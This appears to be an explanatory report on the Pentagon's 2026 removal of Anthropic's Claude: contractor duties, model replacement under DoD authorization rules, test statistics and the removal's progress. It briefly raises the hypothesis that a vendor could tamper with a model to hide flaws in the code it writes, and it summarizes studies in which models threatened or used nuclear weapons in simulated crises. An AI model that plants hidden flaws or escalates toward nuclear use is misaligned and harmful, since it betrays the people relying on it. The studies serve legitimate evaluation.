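The two laws behind the designations differ on new code. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using a general Claude license to write software for a national security system. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could still forbid that use on another basis.

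Section 4713 appears to provide that basis. Its contract clause covers whatever a contractor uses to perform the contract, and Mayer Brown notes that the law also covers products with "embedded or incidental" information technology. Because this designation survived in court, programmers on Pentagon contracts should assume they can't use Claude for that work.

If programmers used Claude to write existing code, that use ended when they finished, so there may be nothing left to remove. But the contractor may still have to report that it used Claude during the contract. A cautious company might therefore report its old code and leave it in place.

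The Pentagon's own security argument is a reason to check code that Claude may have helped write. If Anthropic had tampered with a model, as the government's lawyers said it might, a flaw hidden in the model's code contributions would remain after the model was removed. The sensible response would be to inspect the most critical code for flaws, which doesn't require knowing who or what wrote it. Rewriting all the code Claude might have worked on would cost far more and could introduce new errors.

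A company may have downloaded open-source code from a public site and changed it without dealing with Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Anthropic "provided" that code. Neither Davies nor the laboratory addresses this in the passages journalists have quoted.

### What a list of software components can show

Many suppliers keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program with their versions and makers. It is usually kept for security, so that when someone finds a flaw in a common component, the owner can look up which programs contain it. The same list can reveal some links to Anthropic. A program that calls Claude often includes a small Anthropic library for making the calls. A complete list would include that library and any open-source components from the company.

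However, the list covers what is inside a program, not a model that the program calls over a network. A programmer can call Claude without Anthropic's library, or use a cloud provider's general library, which the list shows under the provider's name. The model may be set by one line in a settings file, which an administrator can change without touching any component. Newer list formats have fields for AI models, but these help only if the supplier fills them in.

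The list also doesn't record which tools people used to write the code, such as text editors or AI assistants. A program with no Anthropic components on its list may still consist largely of code that Claude wrote. The list may also include an Anthropic library left over from an abandoned experiment, even though the program no longer uses Claude. A company has to compare the list with network logs and purchase records to find calls to Claude, and it mostly has to ask its programmers what they remember to find out where Claude helped write code.

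### How the order reached the suppliers

The Air Force issued its own order on May 21, seven weeks after the April memo and almost 11 weeks after the March one. That left 131 of the April memo's 180 days. The order was short and simply referred to "the recent directive" from the chief information officer, so drafting it can hardly explain the delay.

When the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9, 82 days remained before the overall deadline and 54 before the laboratory's own deadline of September 1. A company that first heard of the ban from this letter had 23 days, about an eighth of the original period, to finish its inventory and report by August 1. Companies that had already answered an earlier notice could disregard the letter.

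Companies further down the supply chain could have even less time. If a contractor took a week to ask its suppliers, and they took another week to ask theirs, the last group would have nine days left. Their answers would still have to go back through two companies before August 1.

Some companies heard earlier. The trade associations told the court in April that the Pentagon was already pressing some of their members to start complying "within days or weeks". How much time a company had therefore depended heavily on which office it worked for. The Air Force operates the nuclear bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, so its May order presumably applied to the contractors for those weapons. No similar letter from the Missile Defense Agency appears to be public.

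Some certification forms had just two boxes, and Mayer Brown saw wording so unclear that a company could arguably have ticked either one. Large contractors used longer questionnaires to ask suppliers about their own use of Claude, their products and subcontractors, and any plans to adopt Anthropic's products later. They also asked whether the supplier could remove Claude completely, and by when.

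Some large contractors wanted audits from their suppliers that go beyond the "reasonable inquiry" in the § 4713 clause. Mayer Brown advised companies to state exactly which contracts and systems they had checked. It also suggested keeping separate records of the model's use in contract work, in business systems that support that work, and in purely commercial activities. The business systems are the hardest to classify because the same help desk or document search may serve both military and civilian customers.

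### The burden on contractors

The trade associations argued that contractors had a harder job than the Pentagon and less time to do it. Contractors had to check whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract," not just whether they had sold it to the military. Some of the associations' members used Claude to test their products against the government's security requirements or to find vulnerabilities, so removing it could leave their software less secure until they had a replacement.

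Some members would need at least six months to replace Claude, including development and training. A company that started on the date of the April memo could barely finish by September 29, and one that started on July 9 would need until January 2027.

The associations were supporting Anthropic in court and had reason to stress the difficulty. They named no affected contract and did not say how many members faced a six-month delay. But within days of Hegseth's post, ten defense startups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped or reduced their military use of Claude and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Both accounts can be true because a company can change a chat tool much faster than a product built around a particular model.

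Small subcontractors may also lose help with paperwork. To handle certain sensitive information, a supplier needs a cybersecurity certification called CMMC Level 2, which requires a lot of documentation. JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* argues that AI tools such as Claude had made certification affordable for many of these companies. It is also unclear whether preparing these documents with Claude counts as using it to perform a contract, since a supplier may prepare them before winning one.

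Turner, the contracts lawyer, told Alper in March that he expected many waiver requests. The § 4713 clause lets a contractor ask for a waiver on a particular program. But the trade associations say that Davies's memo "prohibits waivers" and leaves only her own exemption, which a part of the Pentagon has to apply for. If they are right, a missile-defense supplier that could not replace Claude in time would have to persuade the Missile Defense Agency to apply. There could therefore be few formal applications even if many companies wanted more time.

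### Missile-defense and nuclear contractors

A few large companies lead most of these programs. Lockheed Martin makes the THAAD and Aegis systems, and RTX makes the Standard Missile-3 and the AN/TPY-2 radar. Northrop Grumman is developing Sentinel, the next land-based nuclear missile. Each buys parts and software from many smaller companies, so it has to trace their use of Claude as well as its own.

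Lockheed Martin made the clearest statement, promising in early March to follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. It expected "minimal impacts" because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work", as Toropin reported. Boeing's defense division told Axios that it had no active contracts with Anthropic. A Boeing executive added that the two companies had once failed to agree on a partnership because Anthropic was "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry".

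Neither statement is an inventory. A company can have no contract with Anthropic and still use Claude through a cloud provider or a supplier's software. Lockheed Martin's statement came about a week after Hegseth's post, too soon for a full check of its suppliers. It is better evidence that the company could switch models than that it knew everywhere Claude was used. RTX and Northrop Grumman do not appear to have commented publicly on dropping Claude. General Atomics told its suppliers to comply but did not describe its own use.

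Lawyers interviewed for Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026) expected large defense contractors to remove Claude even if the ban failed in court, because the contractors compete for shares of a military budget of about a trillion dollars a year.

The weapons are probably the easiest part to check. Software that guides an interceptor or controls a missile silo runs on closed equipment, so it could not call a model over the internet. Running Claude inside the equipment would require powerful computers, which the designers would have had to plan for. A search is more likely to find Claude in the offices where engineers write code, run simulations and draft manuals, although no public report shows that engineers on these programs used it. If they did, they could stop the same day, but managers would then have to decide whether to recheck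 existing code that had already passed the program's normal tests.

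## Putting another model in its place

Once an office knows which of its tools depend on Claude, it can stop using those tools or connect them to another model. Two people who know the Pentagon's systems gave Scientific American very different accounts of how hard switching models is. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," said a source close to Palantir. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

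The Palantir source and Kahn can both be right because they were describing different parts of the job. The source meant loading a new model onto a platform the government has already approved. Kahn meant the security approvals, the work of disconnecting Claude from each program, and the habits of people who have used it for months.

To replace Claude completely, an office has to choose a model cleared for its network, install it, get approval to run it, and rewrite the instructions and connections made for Claude. It then has to compare the two models on the same tasks, retrain users, run both models side by side for a while, and delete Claude. Pentagon rules cover the approval and deletion in some detail, and the rest is mostly ordinary software engineering.

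### Choosing a model that is cleared for the network

DoD's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025) requires the program manager responsible for a cloud-based tool to choose a service that already has a provisional authorization. This is a general finding that the service is secure enough to hold Pentagon data of a certain sensitivity. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, grants these authorizations, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels.

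| Impact Level | What the service may hold | How most Pentagon users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the unclassified military network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Secret military network |

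A provisional authorization covers a single service, so a company may have a chatbot approved at Level 5 but nothing that an office can use on the Secret network. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that eight companies had agreed by the end of May to put their AI on classified networks. An office replacing Claude still had to find out which of those companies' models were running on its own network.

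At Level 6, the provider has to build a separate copy of its service on equipment it doesn't share with outside customers. This takes time, so the version on the Secret network may be older than the public one. The Department of War (2026) AI strategy, which Hegseth signed in January, calls for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release.

DISA's levels end at Secret. Work above that level follows other rules, and the intelligence agencies have their own approved cloud services. This probably affects some nuclear planning and much of the intelligence on foreign missiles. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) explains that a tool that handles "sensitive compartmented information", the category that protects intelligence sources and methods, needs a second approval from an official who answers to the intelligence agencies.

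### Installing it and getting permission to run it

Installing a model means copying its weights onto suitable servers and starting the software that passes requests to it. On a platform that already offers several models, an administrator may only have to pick another from a list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that each new version of Claude completely replaces the one before, so the Pentagon and its partners already had practice replacing models.

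Getting permission takes longer. After DISA has approved the cloud service in general, a senior official in the organization that will use it, called the authorizing official, must accept the risk of that particular use. This decision is called the authorization to operate.

In its guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, DoD (2025) requires an authorization for the system that hosts a language model, but not a separate one for the model. Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization". Security staff still have to assess the model and file the evidence, including the model's origin, how its maker trained it, and the results of scans and security tests. The authorizing official then decides whether to require a new authorization, and should do so if the change alters the system's risk.

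This rule explains most of the disagreement between Kahn and the Palantir source. Carroll lists Palantir's Foundry among the platforms the government has approved in advance. Such platforms can automatically meet more than 80 percent of the security requirements for software designed to run on them. A new model on one of them may need only an assessment. But an office could face the full process if it built its own tool elsewhere or if its authorizing official sees the new model as a new risk.

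The full process begins with a catalog of more than 1,000 possible security requirements, of which several hundred usually apply to a military system. Authorizing officials interpret these requirements differently and use different forms, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of them. Each approval also covers a particular mission, with its own users and procedures, so one command can't simply rely on another's approval of the same software. Carroll points out that authorizing officials answer for security breaches but not for delays. A cautious official therefore has little reason to choose the quicker route for an unfamiliar model.

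There are no official statistics on how long this takes. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months, but that sample may not be typical. Estimates for Claude are shorter. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* (2026) gives 18 months as the upper limit, citing people in the Pentagon who used the model. Particle News' *Pentagon push to drop Anthropic's Claude meets internal resistance*, a summary of a Reuters report, gives 12 to 18 months for recertifying "some systems". Many of the people behind these estimates wanted to keep Claude, and the estimates are of little use for tools on a platform that already has approval.

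The Pentagon has been trying to speed up authorization. Five months before the ban, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase process for managing cybersecurity risk. One of its principles is to reuse earlier assessments. Hegseth's AI strategy also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. These changes could help with an urgent replacement, but in August 2026 Carroll still called the authorization process "a major operational impediment".

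### What nuclear and missile-defense software needs in addition

An authorization to operate is about security, meaning who can read the data, who can change it, and whether the system will be available. It doesn't establish that a model gives correct answers. DoD's guide states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although test results should inform their decisions. For nuclear forces and missile defense, someone also has to show that the software does what the mission requires.

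The detailed rules for certifying nuclear warning and communications satellites are classified, so outsiders can't tell how the Pentagon would apply them to a language model or how long that would take. The Missile Defense Agency's tests of each software build would cover any code that Claude had helped write, but not Claude itself.

The public rules are stricter for weapons than for office software. An AI model inside a weapon system needs the same assessment as any other model, but the weapon system must go through the traditional authorization process and comply with the directive on autonomous weapons. Carroll, a critic of slow approvals, recommends automatic reuse of approvals elsewhere but would permanently exclude nuclear command systems from it.

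Most support work, such as summarizing reports on foreign missiles, would probably fall outside mission certification. But if a tool sends data directly into a certified system, engineers have to show that a wrong or badly formatted answer can't disturb that system. An office therefore needs to check where the tool's output goes before choosing a new model. Kahn describes Claude as a layer "on top" of other programs, which suggests that most of its output went to people.

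In his strategy, Hegseth told officials that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people want. That view is hard to reconcile with a standard that requires nuclear systems to perform exactly as intended, though it may be sensible for a chatbot that drafts emails.

### Rewriting prompts and connections

A prompt is the written instructions given to a model. Most tools have a standing prompt that users never see, such as an instruction to summarize each report in five lines and flag any mention of an engine test. Programmers usually refine it by trial and error, so the final wording suits the model they tried it on and needs work when that model is replaced. The connections to other programs also need work, because another company's model may take requests in a different format, or write dates and source references in a way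 that the next program can't read.

Maven shows that replacing Claude can be a big job even on Palantir's own platform. Jeans and Stone, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported for Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's "Claude code". One of the two said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. In his strategy, Hegseth had told program managers to buy AI systems with replaceable parts and documented interfaces, but he signed it only seven weeks before the ban, too late to help with tools that already relied on Claude.

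Researchers have measured how well prompts carry over between models, mostly by having software tune a prompt for one model and then giving it to another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for chess puzzles raised the other model's average score in 31 of 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt that helped its own model most lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the untuned originals.

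Model size is a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on a different model. *PMPO* (2025) reports that a small DeepSeek model scored 77 percent on a navigation test with its own prompt, but only 58 percent with one tuned for a model about 20 times larger. A mid-sized Llama model improved from 80 percent with its own prompt to 86 percent with the larger model's. The Llama result contradicts the paper's conclusion that prompts consistently work best on the model they came from.

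*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a test of prompts cut to the shortest length that still worked on a given model. Prompts shortened for a 9-billion-parameter Google model averaged 96.7 percent on five other models, while prompts shortened for a model eight times as large worked less well on other models.

None of these studies used military tasks. A prompt that an officer wrote by hand may carry over to a new model better than one tuned by software, because it may be less closely fitted to the old model. Even so, the results vary too much for an office to move a prompt to a new model without testing it.

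### Comparing the two models on the same tasks

The best test questions are real requests whose answers analysts have already checked. An office should collect them while Claude is still running, so it can test both models on the same questions.

Two models with the same score can make very different mistakes. For example, Claude and its replacement could each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 30 wrong, but have only ten of those errors in common.

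| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude right** | 950 | 20 |
| **Claude wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Both models are 97 percent accurate, but the new model corrects 20 of Claude's mistakes and makes 20 that Claude didn't. The models also may not be equally good in general, because with 40 changed answers, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points.

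Changing the prompt alone can have a similar effect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models with prompts tuned for other models, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but almost one answer in ten differed from the answer the same model gave with its usual prompt. An office that replaces Claude changes the model as well, so it should expect at least some answers to change even if overall accuracy stays about the same.

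Rare errors require a much bigger test. Suppose a tool copies the coordinates of missile tests into a database, and the office wants to show with 95 percent confidence that it gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*. The office needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

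0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

That is about 3,000 trials without an error. One mistake raises the number to about 4,700. The trials also have to be independent. Asking 300 questions ten times each isn't enough, because a model that misreads a report once is likely to misread it again.

If an analyst needs five minutes to check each answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Even a model that averages one mistake in 10,000 answers has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one in 3,000 and failing the test. This kind of test is practical for narrow tasks with clear answers, such as copying coordinates. It doesn't work for summaries, because analysts may disagree about whether leaving out a detail was an error.

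### How models differ in simulated nuclear crises

Some questions have no agreed right answer, such as how far a country should escalate a crisis, but researchers can still give several models the same crisis and compare their choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

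In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose to use a nuclear weapon, and the rate for every other model was below 2 percent.

The choices differed significantly in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models. The models did not differ significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because almost every answer was no. Similar behavior by two models on one subject is therefore little evidence that they will behave similarly on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models.

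The same model also gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 47 percent for both Claude and GPT-5.2, and 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An office that asks each model a question only once could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the models. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows varied answers, so answers might vary less under a stricter one.

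The models' choices also varied by country. Overall, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when North Korea was making the decision, compared with 10 percent for the United States. This may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, each lasting many turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

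| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only a few games, and the 7 percent for Gemini is a single case. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. In both of its cases, the game randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. None of the three models made a concession, even when losing.

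GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A comparison of Claude with its replacement should still include tasks under time pressure, because a model that seems cautious in an ordinary test may not be in a crisis.

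Both studies tested ordinary commercial models, not Claude Gov, and newer versions have since replaced several of those models. Choosing a move in a game is also very different from summarizing intelligence reports, so the findings apply most directly to military exercises. If a staff had used Claude to play an imaginary enemy, a different model could play that enemy noticeably more or less aggressively. Officers might then mistake the effect of a software change for a lesson about the enemy.

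### Retraining users and automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine, can lead people to accept a wrong answer despite having evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't mention it. An analyst might copy a wrong date from a summary, or never learn that the original report called its source unreliable because the summary left that out. The omission is harder to catch because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

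Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of this early in the transition. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. After the switch, they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes, but the new model will make different ones.

In the invented example with 1,000 questions, suppose analysts had learned to recognize all 30 questions Claude got wrong, and checked only those. They would catch all of Claude's errors. If they checked the same 30 questions with the new model, they would catch ten of its errors and miss 20, although it is just as accurate. Real analysts never know a model's failures this well, so the actual effect would be smaller.

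Many users thought Claude was better than its rivals, so they may also check a replacement more carefully at first. The risk of missing its errors could be greatest some weeks later, when the new model has been right often enough for people to relax but they haven't yet learned where it fails.

Good training would therefore concentrate on the new failures, which the comparison test identifies. In the example, these are the 20 questions that Claude got right and the new model got wrong. Instructors can put known errors into practice tasks and see who notices. Supervisors can also have analysts check a random sample of answers against the original reports, since analysts who check only the answers that look suspicious will be choosing them out of old habit.

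### Running both models and deleting Claude

In a parallel run, users keep working with Claude while the new model answers the same requests in the background. Staff compare the answers and then switch the roles, with Claude as the check. Real work exposes problems that a prepared test misses, such as trouble with an unusual kind of report or slow responses when everyone logs in at once. But running both models takes more computing power, and spare capacity on a classified network may be hard to find.

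Agreement between the models doesn't prove that an answer is right. In the example, both models fail ten questions, and they might give the same wrong answer to some of them. Staff should therefore check some of the answers on which the models agree.

After replacing ordinary software, administrators often keep the old version for a while in case the new one fails. Davies's order rules this out after the deadline unless she grants an exemption. The fallback then has to be another approved model, older software or people doing the work by hand. An office that hasn't done the work by hand for a year should practice before Claude is removed.

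When officials delete a model, DoD's guide requires them to account for its weights, data and test results, the software packages it ran in and any web applications. In a cloud service, they destroy the encryption keys, which makes the stored data unreadable. For storage devices, they follow a National Security Agency manual on wiping and destruction. The aim is to keep sensitive material from leaving the Pentagon's control. Most of that material is probably in the stored prompts, documents and answers, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change as people use it.

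Before deleting anything, the office should save its prompts, the results of the comparison and any answers that people relied on for important decisions. If someone later doubts one of those answers, they won't be able to ask Claude the same question again.

### A possible 180-day schedule

The schedule below is for a hypothetical tool that summarizes reports on foreign missile tests for 60 analysts on a Secret network. The tool runs on an approved platform that already offers another suitable model.

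| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | Save Claude's prompts and settings; collect 1,000 past requests with checked answers |
| 10–30 | Choose the new model |
| 30–45 | Install it in an approved test area and scan it for security flaws |
| 45–90 | Rewrite the prompts and connections |
| 60–125 | Assemble the security evidence; the authorizing official decides |
| 75–110 | Compare both models on the 1,000 requests, several times each |
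| 115–130 | Train the analysts |
| 130–165 | Run both models in parallel |
| 165–180 | Switch Claude off, delete it and report that the work is complete |

The approval is the least predictable part. If it comes 30 days late, the parallel run shrinks from 35 days to 10. A manager who is short of time will also be tempted to cut the training, since the tool appears to work just as well without it. If the official asks for a full new authorization and it takes a year, the office will miss the deadline.

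An office could probably replace a chat window with no special prompts or connections in a few weeks once a new model was available. A tool that sends data into a certified nuclear system would be much harder to replace within the 180 days, and its office might have to switch it off or ask Davies for an exemption.

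## How far the removal had got by late 2026

In October 2026 Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. A Taiwanese news site summarized the BBC's report on October 12 (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). The Pentagon does not appear to have published which systems used Claude or when they switched to other models. Most public information about the removal's progress comes from short remarks by a few officials between March and October.

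### From March to October

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported the earliest estimate, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave on March 17. He said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reported that engineers were already preparing other language models for government-controlled environments. By Stanley's estimate, the move could not begin before about April 17, seven weeks into the six months Hegseth had allowed.

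On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with other suppliers for its classified networks. Martin counted seven companies and the Congressional Research Service eight, perhaps because one company joined after the first reports went out. AESOP Academy (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX, Oracle and the startup Reflection. It adds that the agreements cover "Impact Level 7", which presumably means networks above Secret, since the Pentagon's published scale ends at Level 6.

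The obvious candidates to replace Claude under the Pentagon's eight agreements were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, the model made by xAI, which SpaceX now owns. The other agreements included ones with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which are better known for cloud computing than for their own language models, and with Nvidia, which is better known for chips.

On September 10, Michael told journalists at a defense industry conference, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," Vincent reported. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, the 90 percent referred to the Pentagon's classified AI workload.

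If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had changed over by about July 10, less than three months after the earliest start date consistent with Stanley's estimate. That is much faster than the 12 to 18 months some people at the Pentagon had predicted for certain systems, perhaps because Maven runs on an already approved platform.

Several sources told the BBC that the military used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. Part of the delay has been attributed to the complexity of the systems that contained it. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play, and that removing one after integrating it is painful. Together with the officials' confirmation, these accounts place the last use between the first days of October and October 12, slightly after the September 29 deadline.

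Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports a longer delay of more than a month, which it says nobody has explained. It counts from Hegseth's original deadline in late August. Davies's later deadline accounts for 33 days of that delay, so the removal overran the later deadline by at most about two weeks.

### Whether Claude had left Maven by the summer

The BBC's sources described people using Claude in the military's main intelligence and data systems to sort satellite and drone imagery and help identify possible targets. This sounds very much like Maven. If it was, their account conflicts with Michael's statement in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier.

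Both accounts could be true if Michael was describing where people did most of their work and the BBC's sources were describing what was still installed. Staff might, for example, have moved most of their work but kept Claude as a backup that still answered some requests. This is a loose reading of Michael, who said "all" of the work had moved.

The late use may instead have taken place outside Maven. Some offices had used Claude to analyze imagery under the July 2025 pilot program, without Palantir's software. Their work could have been part of the 10 percent that Michael said was unfinished. This explanation is consistent with both his statement and the BBC's description of imagery analysis, so it is perhaps the more likely of the two.

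Michael or the BBC's sources may also have been wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without the company. He was also speaking from headquarters about software that many commands use, and a command at war may have switched later than he had heard. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and some may have been describing how Maven worked earlier in the year.

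The Pentagon has not released Maven's records of requests to Claude after July, which could settle the question. No requests would mean that Michael was right, a small number would suggest that Claude had become a backup, and steady daily use would mean that he was wrong.

### What officials said about the replacements

The Pentagon began testing other companies' models at the start of March, three days after Hegseth's post. It recruited 25 "power users", who already relied heavily on the department's AI tools, from five theater commands, which direct US forces in particular regions. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven so the Pentagon could find out which ones they preferred and which best supported military operations. A senior defense official described the trial anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report appears in The Star as *Pentagon tests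 rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

According to the official, the models responded differently to the same prompts, and tailoring the prompts to each model improved its results. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's model, but they were less resistant to trying others than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not give scores or interim rankings. The official said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation, but it does not appear to have done so.

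Without details of the method, the users' preferences are hard to interpret. The official didn't say whether the users knew which model they were using. If they did, they also knew that the Pentagon was getting rid of Claude, and they had little reason to argue for it. The group was also small enough for chance to produce a clear majority. If each of the 25 users chose between two equally good models, one model would win by at least 15 votes to 10 about 42 percent of the time. The chance of a result at least that uneven falls below 5 percent only when the winning model needs 18 or more votes.

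The trial also couldn't show how well a model would work inside Maven. Users could judge the model's answers on a separate platform, but they weren't testing it with the prompts and connections that Palantir had built around Claude.

In September Michael was more enthusiastic. He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". He added that each model had strengths for different missions.

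Michael was passing on what users had told him, and he cited no measurements. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. OpenAI had been releasing new models throughout the year, but the Pentagon had little reason to install a new Claude after ordering its removal in March, so users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. They could tell from this whether they were better off than before, but not whether ChatGPT was better than the newer Claude they could have had. Grok's speed is useful, but it doesn't show how often Grok is wrong.

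The official who told Vincent about getting far more done with Claude at home was comparing it with the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, which the official complained offered no way to connect other programs to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. These are limits of the service and would have applied to Claude too. GenAI.mil is also for unclassified work, so the complaint is poor evidence about the models that replaced Claude on classified networks.

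Michael's better argument for the change didn't depend on which model was best. He said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company changes every month or even every week. If the installed model had fallen behind, troops would have been stuck with it. The official who described the trial similarly said the Pentagon wanted several models available so that no supplier would have a favored position.

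### Exemptions and the NSA's use of Mythos

Davies is not publicly known to have granted an exemption under either memo. This is weak evidence that she granted none, because neither she nor an office that asked to keep Claude for a classified mission would have a reason to announce it. If the BBC's sources were right about early October, those users either had an exemption for the days after September 29 or were late.

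The best-known apparent exception is the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA). On April 19 Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. It also reported that use of the model was spreading within the department, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Anthropic, the NSA and the Pentagon had not responded to its questions.

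In June, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the NSA was using Claude Mythos to attack foreign networks and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The loss may have been brief, because on July 1 the government was about to lift export controls on the model, and Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected its users to get it back.

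Under Davies's order, the NSA needed permission to use Mythos, but no official has publicly explained what form it took. An exemption from Davies is the obvious explanation, since offensive cyber operations are mission-critical and Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. She could grant one only where no viable alternative existed, and in May Michael predicted that Anthropic's rivals would release similarly capable models every month or two. If he was right, the case for exempting Mythos would not have lasted long.

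Breaking Defense points to another possible basis, the waiver rule in the president's June 2026 memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order also covers subcontractors. Agencies may set up a process for granting waivers. These differ from Davies's exemptions in several ways.

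| | Exemption from Davies | Waiver under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Using an Anthropic product after the removal deadline | Keeping a contract with a company whose conduct conflicts with the memorandum |
| Who decides | Davies alone | The defense secretary for Pentagon systems, the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems |
| Grounds | Mission-critical work that directly supports operations and has no viable alternative | A need of national security, such as operations, testing or sharing intelligence on threats |
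| Maximum length | None reported | One year |
| Reporting | None reported | Written notice to two of the president's assistants within 30 days |

The waiver is easier to justify because it does not require every alternative to be unworkable. An agency could, for example, keep a contract to test a company's model. However, a waiver protects only the contract. The memorandum does not cancel Davies's order to remove the product, so an NSA office might need both permissions.

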